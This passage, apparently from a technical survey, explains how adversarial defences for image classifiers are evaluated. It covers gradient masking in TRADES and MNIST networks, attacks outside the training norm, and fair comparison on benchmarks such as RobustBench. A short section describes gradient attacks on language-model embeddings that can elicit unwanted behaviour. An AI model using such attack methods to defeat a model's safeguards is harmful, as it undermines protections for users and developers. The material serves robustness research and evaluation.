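The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, to penalise any change in the output that an attack can cause. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. As in logit pairing, the second term trains the network to match its output on the attacked image to its output on the clean one, and it does not use the correct label.

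Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a ten-step training attack. Two runs that differed only in random seed could end very differently.

| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

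The unstable network has higher PGD accuracy than the regular one, but its accuracy falls by about half under AutoAttack. Nearly all of that drop comes from Square Attack, the component that uses no gradients.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if Square Attack lowered accuracy at least eight points further than PGD. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten at a learning rate of 0.1.

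| $\beta$ | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate helped at $\beta=3$. The number of classes also mattered. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, only one run in six was unstable at $\beta=1$ and none at higher values. Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant, whereas developers usually lower it during training. When Li and colleagues lowered it, all three runs at $\beta=1$ still failed, with 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack, but none of the three runs at $\beta=3$ failed. Results obtained with $\beta=6$ are therefore mostly safe from this problem, but one run in ten was unstable at the smallest batch size, so they are still worth checking.

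Developers usually measure accuracy under a short PGD attack after each epoch and keep the weights that score highest. This makes the problem worse, because gradient masking raises that accuracy, so the procedure tends to select weights with masked gradients.

#### Watching for the failure during training

To catch these epochs, Li and colleagues used a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attacked image $x^k$ it is

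$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

which estimates how much further the attack could still raise the loss if the surface were linear. Take two pixels, an epsilon of 0.1 and a gradient of (3, −4). If the attack has changed the pixels by (0.1, −0.1), each is already at the best edge of its range and the value is 0. If it has changed them by (0.1, 0.1), moving the second pixel to −0.1 would gain $4\times0.2$, so the value is 0.8.

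In the unstable runs, this measure rose sharply while PGD accuracy barely changed. A low value doesn't rule out a problem, because the measure is also 0 when the gradient vanishes, as happened on the ballot-reading networks.

At the epoch when one run became unstable, accuracy on the training attack's examples briefly rose above accuracy on clean training images. Label leaking under FGSM had the same effect, but a ten-step attack leaves a less recognisable pattern. Li and colleagues think the network instead reached a region where gradient attacks can't change its output much. They also saw the gradient of the second loss term spike in certain batches while that of the clean term stayed steady, and they attribute the failure to the second term. Their account doesn't explain why the failure becomes rarer as $\beta$ gives that term more weight. Perhaps a low $\beta$ lets the clean loss dominate,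 so that hiding the gradients becomes the easiest way to reduce both terms.

Some runs recovered on their own after a batch that caused an unusually large update. To imitate this, Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in the first ten batches after FOSC crossed a threshold. On the seeds that had failed, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs, while PGD accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5%.

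### Defences trained on smallest-change attacks

Smallest-change attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner usually stop just past the boundary between classes. Training on their examples pushes that boundary outwards a little at a time, whereas PGD training uses the highest-loss point it can find within a fixed distance, epsilon, of the original input.

When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced DeepFool, they also fine-tuned networks on its examples and found that DeepFool then needed larger changes to fool them. This tested the networks with the same attack used to train them. *Deep Defense*, by Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), built DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary into the training loss and measured robustness mainly with DeepFool and FGSM. Both attacks rely on a linear approximation of the network around the current point, so a curved loss surface could cause the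 same errors in both. Neither set of results measures how the networks would perform under PGD with many steps and restarts.

The Carlini-Wagner attack can take thousands of gradient steps per image, which makes it too slow for most adversarial training. In 2018, Rony and colleagues designed a faster alternative, the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN). It takes a gradient step, then rescales the total change to a chosen L2 length. If the model misclassifies the current image, the next length is slightly shorter, and otherwise it is slightly longer. DDN gets close to the Carlini-Wagner results in about a hundred steps.

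Their DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network had 66.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 limit of 0.5 in Croce and Hein's tests, about one point below the 67.6% reported earlier. AutoAttack is a strong test that combines four attacks, two of them versions of PGD. The network was not trained on any of the four, so this result is good evidence that training on a smallest-change attack can produce real robustness.

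### What separates the survivors from the failures

The number of steps in the training attack doesn't explain the difference. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, the same number as thermometer training, and the unstable TRADES networks were trained with ten.

A better predictor is whether the training attack targeted the network to be deployed, using inputs that can occur. PGD and DDN training do this, but LS-PGA training did not. Requiring the network to classify the adversarial examples correctly also seems to help. ALP did little harm when Mosbach and colleagues added it to training on PGD examples, but the released model failed almost completely. TRADES is an exception, because it lacks this requirement but is still usually robust at $\beta=6$.

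A description of the training method is not enough to judge a defence's robustness reliably, since two TRADES runs with the same settings can differ by ten points in accuracy under AutoAttack. It is more informative to measure how much accuracy depends on the settings of the test attack. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, going from 20-step PGD to the strongest attack lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by two points and the label-smoothed network's by nearly 75. An evaluator can get an early indication of this dependence by repeating PGD with a few very different step sizes and several restarts, then running Square Attack on the images the network still classifies correctly.

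## Attacks of a different norm or kind from the training attack

Training a network to resist small changes to every pixel may do little against large changes to a few pixels, or against a slight rotation. These attacks lie outside the perturbation set used in training, so their success usually shows a limit of the defence and doesn't refute the developer's claim. But real attackers don't have to keep to the developer's norm, so it is useful to know how far the robustness extends. PGD can greatly overestimate this, because a network's gradients may be informative in the training norm but useless in another.

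### How far a limit in one norm reaches in another

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with limits of 8/255 for L-infinity, 128/255 for L2 and 2000/255 for L1. For an image of 3,072 values, the table gives the largest change, measured in each norm, that each limit allows.

| Limit | Largest L-infinity size | Largest L2 size | Largest L1 size |
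|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2, 128/255 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 27.8 |
| L1, 2000/255 | 1 | 2.78 | 7.84 |

None of the three sets contains another. The L-infinity limit allows changes more than three times as long as the L2 limit, but the L2 limit lets a single value change 16 times as much. If the valid pixel range is ignored, the L-infinity set has about $10^{691}$ times the volume of the L2 set, which in turn has about $10^{1324}$ times the volume of the L1 set. Volume is a poor guide to protection, however, because an attack searches for extreme changes in a few particular directions.

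Robustness to every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 would guarantee robustness to L2 and L1 changes of only up to 8/255, because a larger change could fall entirely on one input value. This bound is a sixteenth of the L2 limit and 1/250 of the L1 limit. Robustness to every L2 change of up to 128/255 would guarantee robustness to L-infinity changes of only up to 2.3/255.

Two linear models can have the same L-infinity robustness but very different L2 robustness. Suppose the first model puts a weight of 1 on a single input value, the second puts a weight of 1/3072 on each of 3072 input values, and both have a margin of 0.1 on some image. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 lowers either margin by 0.031 and fails. An L2 attack at 128/255 can put its whole perturbation on the one value the first model uses, which lowers that margin by 0.50 and fools the model. Against the second model, an L2 attack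 of the same size lowers the margin by only 0.009 and fails.

Adversarially trained networks are often more robust than the guarantee requires, but the extra robustness varies. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained wide CIFAR-10 networks on one attack each. The network trained on L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of that size and 16.4% under L1 attacks of up to 2000/255. The network trained on L1 changes kept 66.2% under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L-infinity attacks.

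An L1 test needs a different gradient step. The step that raises the loss fastest for its L1 size changes only the value with the largest gradient, so 100 steps can alter at most 100 of the 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack called sparse L1 descent, which changes a chosen share of the values at each step, such as 1%, or about 31 values. It also skips values that are already at the end of the pixel range and can't move further.

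### The handwritten digit networks

The clearest case of misleading results in a new norm comes from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier on L-infinity PGD at an epsilon of 0.3, and it seemed to resist L2 PGD. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked this classifier with many methods at an L2 limit of 1.5.

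| L2 attack | Undefended network | Network of Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 18% | 91% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 13% | 88% |
| Pointwise Attack | 91% | 71% |
| Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
| All attacks combined | 8% | 35% |

The first two attacks follow gradients, and the next two use only the predicted class. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack adds random black and white pixels until the network misclassifies the image, then restores as many of the changed pixels as it can without making the prediction correct again.

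The defended network looked nearly perfect under the gradient attacks, but the Boundary Attack, which does not use gradients, fooled it with much smaller changes. Their median L2 size was 1.4, compared with 4.8 for the Basic Iterative Method. For the undefended network, the smallest changes found had a median size of 1.1, so L-infinity training had added only a little L2 robustness. When the attacker could change up to 12 pixels by any amount, the defended network's accuracy was 0%, compared with 19% for the undefended one.

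Tramèr and Boneh repeated the comparison with networks they had trained themselves, using an L2 limit of 2 and 1,000 test images.

| Training attack | L2 PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| L-infinity | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L1 | 53.0% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| L2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

Under L2 PGD, the network trained on L-infinity changes scored higher than the one trained on L2 changes, even though it was hardly more robust to L2 changes than the undefended network. The L1 results followed the same pattern. At an L1 limit of 10, the L-infinity network kept 66.9% accuracy under sparse L1 descent but only 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack.

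Here a black-box attack lowers accuracy by over 50 points more than a white-box one, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. The same network showed no such sign under L-infinity, the norm it was trained on, where PGD left 91.1% accuracy and a gradient-free attack left 98.5%. An evaluator who has checked for masking under L-infinity therefore has to check again under L2 and L1.

### How a threshold hides the gradient

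Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer. Nearly all of its filters had very small weights, but three had a single large weight and worked as thresholds on individual pixels:

$$z = \max\big(0,\; a\,(x-0.3)\big)$$

$x$ is the pixel's value and $a$ is a positive constant. Some of these filters used a threshold of 0.7 instead. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, so an attacker who can change them by at most 0.3 can't push a black pixel above 0.3 or a white one below 0.7. The filters do protect against L-infinity changes, because these changes never switch them on or off.

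An L2 attacker can cross the threshold but gets no hint that doing so would help. Suppose the network's margin is

$$m = 1 - 2\sum_i \max(0,\; x_i-0.3)$$

where the sum runs over background pixels that are all 0. The slope is zero for every pixel. But raising a single pixel to 0.9 lowers the margin to −0.2, and this change has an L2 size of only 0.9. A random start rarely helps. A random change of L2 size 2, spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, typically moves each one by about 0.07, far short of 0.3.

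In the real network, the filters with small weights still respond below the threshold, so the gradient isn't exactly zero. PGD follows this weak gradient and misses the large drop beyond the threshold. The Boundary Attack starts on the far side of that drop and only has to move back towards the original image.

An earlier explanation was that adversarial training makes the gradients too small. Tramèr and Boneh object that this wouldn't explain why PGD works well on the same network under L-infinity. Schott and colleagues provide some independent support for the threshold account. They took a network without adversarial training and rounded each pixel to 0 or 1 before classification. The median L-infinity change needed to fool it was 0.34, the same as for the PGD-trained network. However, its accuracy at the limit of 0.3 was only 64%, compared with 88% for the PGD-trained network.

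Schott and colleagues describe the PGD-trained network as overfitted to the L-infinity norm. Tramèr and Boneh consider this somewhat unfair, because the network does exactly what it was trained to do, but the disagreement doesn't affect the measurements.

Thresholds work on MNIST because its pixel values cluster at the two ends of the range. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have many values in between, and the L-infinity network trained on them showed no sign of the problem. Among L1 attacks, sparse L1 descent, which uses gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to 19.4%, while the Pointwise Attack reduced it only to 52.7%.

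### Training on several attacks

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of attack that matters. For each training image, the developer runs all the attacks and either trains on the example with the highest loss (the "max" strategy) or averages the loss over all the examples (the "avg" strategy). Tramèr and Boneh tried both. The table gives results for the "max" strategy, counting an image as robust only if no attack makes the network misclassify it. The rotation attack rotates images by up to 30 degrees and shifts them by up to 3 pixels. If robustness to one attack did not reduce robustness to another, the two accuracy columns could be equal.

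| Images | Attacks | Specialised networks, lowest accuracy | One network trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity, L1, L2 | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| MNIST | L-infinity, rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% |

The combined networks are much more robust to multiple attacks than any specialised one. On CIFAR-10, the specialised L-infinity network withstood both L-infinity and L1 attacks on only 16.4% of images. But the combined networks lose five to eight points of robustness in three of the four cases, and their training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The CIFAR-10 networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training examples, which means much of what they learned didn't carry over to new images.

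Gradient masking also contributed to the 19-point loss in the first row. The MNIST network trained on all three norms learned thresholds to resist L-infinity changes, and these hid its gradients from the L1 and L2 attacks used in training. Its accuracy was 75.7% under L2 PGD and 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. The masking appeared even though training used strong iterative attacks, whereas researchers had tended to attribute masking to weak ones.

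*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same problem with both strategies on MNIST, and finds that the results are very sensitive to the training settings. Its alternative, multi-steepest descent, builds a single adversarial example by trying an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 update at each step and keeping whichever raises the loss most.

#### Must one kind of robustness cost another?

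Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no network can resist two kinds of attack at once. In their example, each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the class. Each of many weak features has a mean of $\eta$ for class +1 and $-\eta$ for class −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.02$, the sign of their sum matches the class 97.7% of the time.

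The L-infinity attacker may move every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.04. This is enough to make the weak features of a +1 input look like those of a −1 input, while the strong feature stays close to +1. The L1 attacker may make a total change of 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature of a −1 input to +1 without changing the weak features. The two attacked inputs then have the same distribution, with a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1. Because they belong to opposite classes, a classifier can't label both correctly, and no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks.

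The proof assumes very simple data and perturbation limits large enough to reverse each type of feature completely. It shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but the five-point losses on CIFAR-10 may have other causes, such as imperfect training.

In some cases, robustness in two norms brings robustness in a third. Consider a linear model with weights $w$ and margin $m$ that withstands L-infinity changes of up to $\epsilon_\infty$ and L1 changes of up to $\epsilon_1$. Then $\epsilon_\infty\lVert w\rVert_1 < m$ and $\epsilon_1\max_i|w_i| < m$. Since $\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \le \lVert w\rVert_1 \max_i|w_i|$, the model also withstands every L2 change of up to

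$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty\,\epsilon_1}$$

For the limits of 8/255 and 2000/255, this is 0.496, close to the usual L2 limit of 0.502. Networks aren't linear, but the calculation suggests why training on the two extreme norms might be enough.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses this idea to reduce the amount of training needed. It fine-tunes a network that is already robust in one norm, using "extreme norms" adversarial training. Three epochs on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, produced networks with some robustness in all three norms, even when the original network had no robustness in one of them.

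#### Attacks that combine two kinds of change

A network that withstands each attack separately can still fail when the attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use, for instance, 40% of the allowed rotation and 60% of the allowed L-infinity change. On networks trained with the "max" strategy, such mixtures lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

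Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes had less effect, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear model, mixing would do no better than the stronger of the two attacks alone. Using 40% of one budget and 60% of the other lowers the margin by 40% of the first attack's full effect plus 60% of the second's, which can't exceed the larger of the two full effects. This argument doesn't cover rotations, because a rotation isn't a simple addition to the pixel values.

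### Attacks the developer did not foresee

Training on several attacks requires knowing which ones to expect. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well networks withstand attacks they were not trained on. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with eight attacks. Six count as unforeseen: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG-compressed form of the image, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise, each optimised to fool the network.

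Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so they compare each network with specialists. For an attack $A$ at six strengths, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training on that attack achieved. A score of 50 means that the network is half as accurate as networks trained on the attack. Testing at six strengths matters because one L2-trained network seemed to resist elastic warping at low strengths but failed at higher ones.

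| Training (epsilon on the 0–255 scale) | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Average unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity, 16, and L2, 4800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Moderate L-infinity training tripled the average score on unforeseen attacks. Raising epsilon from 4 to 16 improved the L-infinity score by 17 points but lowered the unforeseen score by about five. A developer who tested only with L-infinity PGD would have missed this decline. L2 training generalised best, and adding L-infinity training to it doubled the computation but raised the score by only 0.2 points.

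Networks can gain some of this robustness without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, raised a standard network's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 and did not reduce its clean accuracy. All the attacks in the study aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist than untargeted attacks. The specialists were tested on the same attacks, so the comparison between networks is more reliable than the raw accuracies.

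#### Average and worst-case results

Dai and colleagues extended this approach to CIFAR-10, testing 16 published models with nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The nine types cover the three norms, colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic warping, two kinds of JPEG change, and changes limited by LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on another network's internal features. No model had been trained on all nine.

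Each model's accuracy under an attack is also divided by that of a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, to give a score out of 100. The highest average score among the 16 models was 67.76, and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. All 16 therefore did worse in the worst case than a classifier that gives every image the same label. Such a classifier would score at least 10, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and its accuracy would stay at 10% under every attack.

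An attack that is too weak can overstate the specialist's accuracy as well as the model's, so the score is not a strict upper bound. But a worst-case score of 3.30 means the model's accuracy was at most 3.3% under some attack, and a stronger attack could only lower that accuracy. The worst case is also a severe standard, because a single bad result out of 180 determines it.

Attacks that move pixels did the most damage. The highest score any model reached was 38.48 on elastic warping and 50.35 on small displacements. These scores came from two different models, neither of which was in the top three by average score. The norms partly explain this. Moving a vertical black-white edge across the full height of a CIFAR-10 image by one pixel changes 96 values from 0 to 1. A person would barely notice the change, but its L2 norm is 9.8, nearly 20 times the usual limit.

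The model with the best average was trained on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks with extra data. A model trained on L2 alone, with a million synthetic images, came close at 65.44. Without extra data, the three-norm method scored 63.54, so more data may help the average about as much as more norms do. In a controlled comparison, extra data raised the average but made little difference to the worst case.

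Training networks for longer on LPIPS-limited changes raised their average score but lowered their worst-case score, mainly because elastic warping became more effective. Larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones on both scores, whereas earlier researchers had found the opposite when the training and test attacks matched.

### Adding new attacks over time

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies how a developer who learns of a new attack can update an existing network instead of starting again. The method first trains the network on the known attacks, then fine-tunes it on each new one as it appears. Fine-tuning on a new attack can undo robustness to the old ones, so the method adds a penalty on the network's class scores to limit this effect.

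Talluri notes that the experiments cover more than 100 combinations of attacks and that the penalty helps the network retain its earlier robustness. He also points out that all the attacks came from a fixed list, so the results don't guarantee robustness to other kinds. After each update, the evaluator should rerun the old attacks as well as the new one, and include a gradient-free attack for every norm. Gradient-free attacks are needed because training on an additional norm can hide gradients in the others, as it did in the MNIST networks.

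### Language models

A language model converts each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A model trained to resist changes to text can still fail when an evaluator makes continuous changes to these vectors. Most of the resulting vectors correspond to no text, so they never appeared in training. This test is stronger than a text-only attack, which is limited to a finite vocabulary, because the evaluator can use any vector between those of the vocabulary and follow the gradient directly.

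The evaluator needs access to the model's internals, so the result matters most for models whose weights are public. A successful attack shows that the model can still produce the unwanted behaviour, but not that there is a text input that would trigger it. Resisting the attack does not prove that the model is robust to text either. If the evaluator allows only changes smaller than the distance between two words' vectors, the test excludes swapping one word for the other, which a text-only attacker could do.

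## How to compare results across defences

If one paper reports a robust accuracy of 57% and another reports 47%, the first defence may be better, but a larger network, more training images, a smaller epsilon or a weaker attack can also account for much of the difference.

### What has to match

The data set, the norm and epsilon define the problem, so results that differ in any of these can't be compared. For example, when Croce and Hein tested JEM-10, a CIFAR-10 classifier with a random component, its accuracy was 47.97% at an epsilon of 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255.

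Defences should also be compared on test images prepared in the same way. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, measured a ResNet-18 network's robust accuracy as 50.00% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 37.07% on test images whose colours and geometry they had first altered at random.

Larger networks usually do better. When Addepalli and colleagues kept the training method and test attack the same but switched to a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, accuracy rose from 50.00% to 55.58%. Comparing defences on different architectures can even reverse a conclusion. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module called A3 to PGD-trained networks and ran AutoAttack on them.

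| Network | PGD training alone | PGD training with A3 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.28% | 47.28% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48.18% | 51.62% |

The module adds about three points to either network. But a reader who compared A3 on the small network with plain PGD training on the large one would conclude that the module lowers robustness.

Extra training data has a similar effect, whether real photographs or generated images. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Xin Yao, 2026) therefore bans extra data. It compares more than twenty fast training methods using the same architectures, training schedule, optimiser and image alterations.

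The baseline should use the same training aids as the new method. In the benchmark results that Pan quotes, PGD training reached 44.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and 50.49% when the developers also averaged the network's weights over the course of training. A new method that used averaging and reached 49% would score nearly five points above the first baseline but below the second.

When comparing two defences, the evaluator has to attack both with the same loss, number of steps, step size, number of restarts and target classes. If one defence needs a specially adapted attack, though, running the same fixed attack on both is unfair. The evaluator should then compare the lowest accuracy each defence had under a serious attempt to break it, and report how much effort went into each attempt.

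#### Which weights the developers tested

Robust accuracy changes during training, so a result also depends on which checkpoint (saved version of the network) the developers chose. The fast-training benchmark uses ten-step PGD accuracy on 1,000 images set aside from the training data to select the checkpoint, then evaluates it on the test set.

Reporting the highest of many test scores exaggerates robustness. Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the developers test each on a different random sample of 1,000 images. The best of the 100 scores would be about 54% by luck. Testing every checkpoint on the same images reduces this effect, because the checkpoints' errors then largely coincide, but doesn't eliminate it.

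Plain FGSM training shows how much the choice of weights can matter. It normally ends in catastrophic overfitting, but it scores 37.28% under AutoAttack in the benchmark. The benchmark keeps a running average of the weights, which is slower to collapse. The final weights of the same network, trained without averaging, would probably score near zero.

### How much of a difference is chance

Even with identical settings, a score varies with the choice of test images. For a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

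$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Test images | Margin of error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 2,500 | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

The margin of error for the difference between two networks' scores is larger than for a single score, because both scores vary. If each network is tested on its own random sample of 1,000 images, the margin is about 4.4 percentage points.

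Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, only the first network withstands the attack on 40 and only the second withstands it on 20. The first leads by two points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Images on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the lead. Pan found that 16 healthy networks from different training methods largely agreed on which images were hard, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, so most pairs should disagree on few images. Papers rarely publish the per-image results that later researchers would need to make this comparison.

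Training also introduces chance variation, which more test images can't reduce. In the same benchmark, a fast method called ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation between runs of 25.27 points. An average like this combines successful and failed runs, and perhaps no network scored close to it. Developers of such a method should report the result of every run.

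The margin of error covers only chance, not the upward bias of a weak attack.

### A score that is not like for like

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wang got this result by adding a new final stage to a network that had scored 74.1% in the same test and ranked first on RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models.

To save computation, Wang simplified the RobustBench test by attacking only 25% of the CIFAR-10 test images, running 40 steps per attack instead of 100, and leaving out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four components. Wang estimates that these changes raise scores by about 0.5 points. Using 2,500 images also gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points at this level of accuracy. The 76.4% score therefore can't be placed directly on the RobustBench list.

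Leaving out an attack affects the results for some networks more than others. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeted Auto-PGD alone reduced the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 59.54%, and the full AutoAttack reduced it only to 59.53%. But on the network trained with bilateral adversarial training, described earlier, FAB was the most effective single attack.

Wang's comparison of the network before and after the change is fairer, because both versions faced the same images and the same number of attack steps. But it may still favour the new version. The new final stage compares an image's internal features with a prototype for each class and chooses the nearest. It computes part of each prototype from the current batch of images, grouped by the original classifier's predictions. A tiny change to an image can switch its group and change the prototypes abruptly, which disrupts gradient attacks.

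To address this problem, Wang made adversarial examples on two stand-ins, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new stage, then ran Square Attack on the real system. This is much better than relying on the real system's misleading gradients. But the examples from the stand-ins were designed for approximations of the new network, whereas the attack on the original network was designed directly for it, so the 2.3-point gain could be partly due to a weaker attack. A repeat test would also need to use the same batches, because an image's result can depend on the other images in its batch.

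### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein made the largest early attempt to compare defences on equal terms, testing over 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without a random component, 13 scored more than ten points below their published accuracy, and eight of those scored more than 30 points below. But 24 of the 46 models in the main comparison lost fewer than four points.

The largest falls in robust accuracy were among the defences with the highest claimed values. The table lists the five highest claims for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with PGD training for comparison. The third column shows robust accuracy under a single run of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

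| Defence | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% |
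| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |

Four of the five ended up with lower accuracy than PGD training, although their reported accuracies were more than eleven points higher. Altogether, 16 of the other 24 networks in this group had a higher reported accuracy than PGD training, but only nine had a higher accuracy under AutoAttack. The three best of those nine used extra data or pre-training, so even their higher accuracy doesn't show that their training method was better.

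These four models had probably been tested with a decent PGD attack by their developers, since their published accuracies were already lower than those under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Over all 49 models, that attack reduced accuracy below the published figure on only 21, whereas targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss did so on 45. Improving only the step size would therefore have missed most of the overestimated accuracies.

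Accuracy under attack also fell sharply for defences that changed the network or its training loss in unusual ways. It fell from 32.32% to 0.28% for restricting the hidden space, a defence that tries to keep classes apart inside the network, and from 52.4% to 18.50% for an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network. The largest fall was on handwritten digits, from 64.25% to 0.00% for a network by Taghanaki and colleagues.

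Defences with random components also did badly. Seven of their nine results fell by more than ten points, and JEM-10 at 8/255 fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. Results for close variants of ordinary adversarial training mostly fell by zero to six points.

High clean accuracy was a useful warning at the time. All seven CIFAR-10 networks in the 8/255 group with at least 89.9% clean accuracy lost 15 points or more. The warning has since become less reliable. The network that ranked first in Wang's listing has 93.7% clean accuracy and still kept about 74% accuracy under a fairly strong attack.

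AutoAttack left one digit-recognition network with 93.96% accuracy, and a mathematical proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The network's true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, so no later attack within the same perturbation limit can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 points.

### RobustBench standings

RobustBench applies a standard AutoAttack test to submitted models, which removes many of the differences in testing between papers. Wang gives the 2026 ranks of eleven models from eight papers. The accuracies below come from Wang's shortened test, so on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they are about half a percentage point higher than the official scores.

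| Images and epsilon | Rank | Architecture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43 | WideResNet-70-16 | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 1 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 4 | WideResNet-28-10 | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17 | WideResNet-34-20 | 31.5% |
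| ImageNet, 4/255 | 1 | Swin-L | 58.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 6 | ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse | 58.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 16 | ConvNeXt-T | 48.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 26 | ViT-B | 33.0% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading CIFAR-10 network using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Its official score should be about 73.6%, nearly 30 points above the 44.04% that Croce and Hein measured for PGD training in 2020. The data set, limit and attack suite are the same, so the improvement in robustness is large. But the list doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better training methods and how much from larger networks, more data and more computation.

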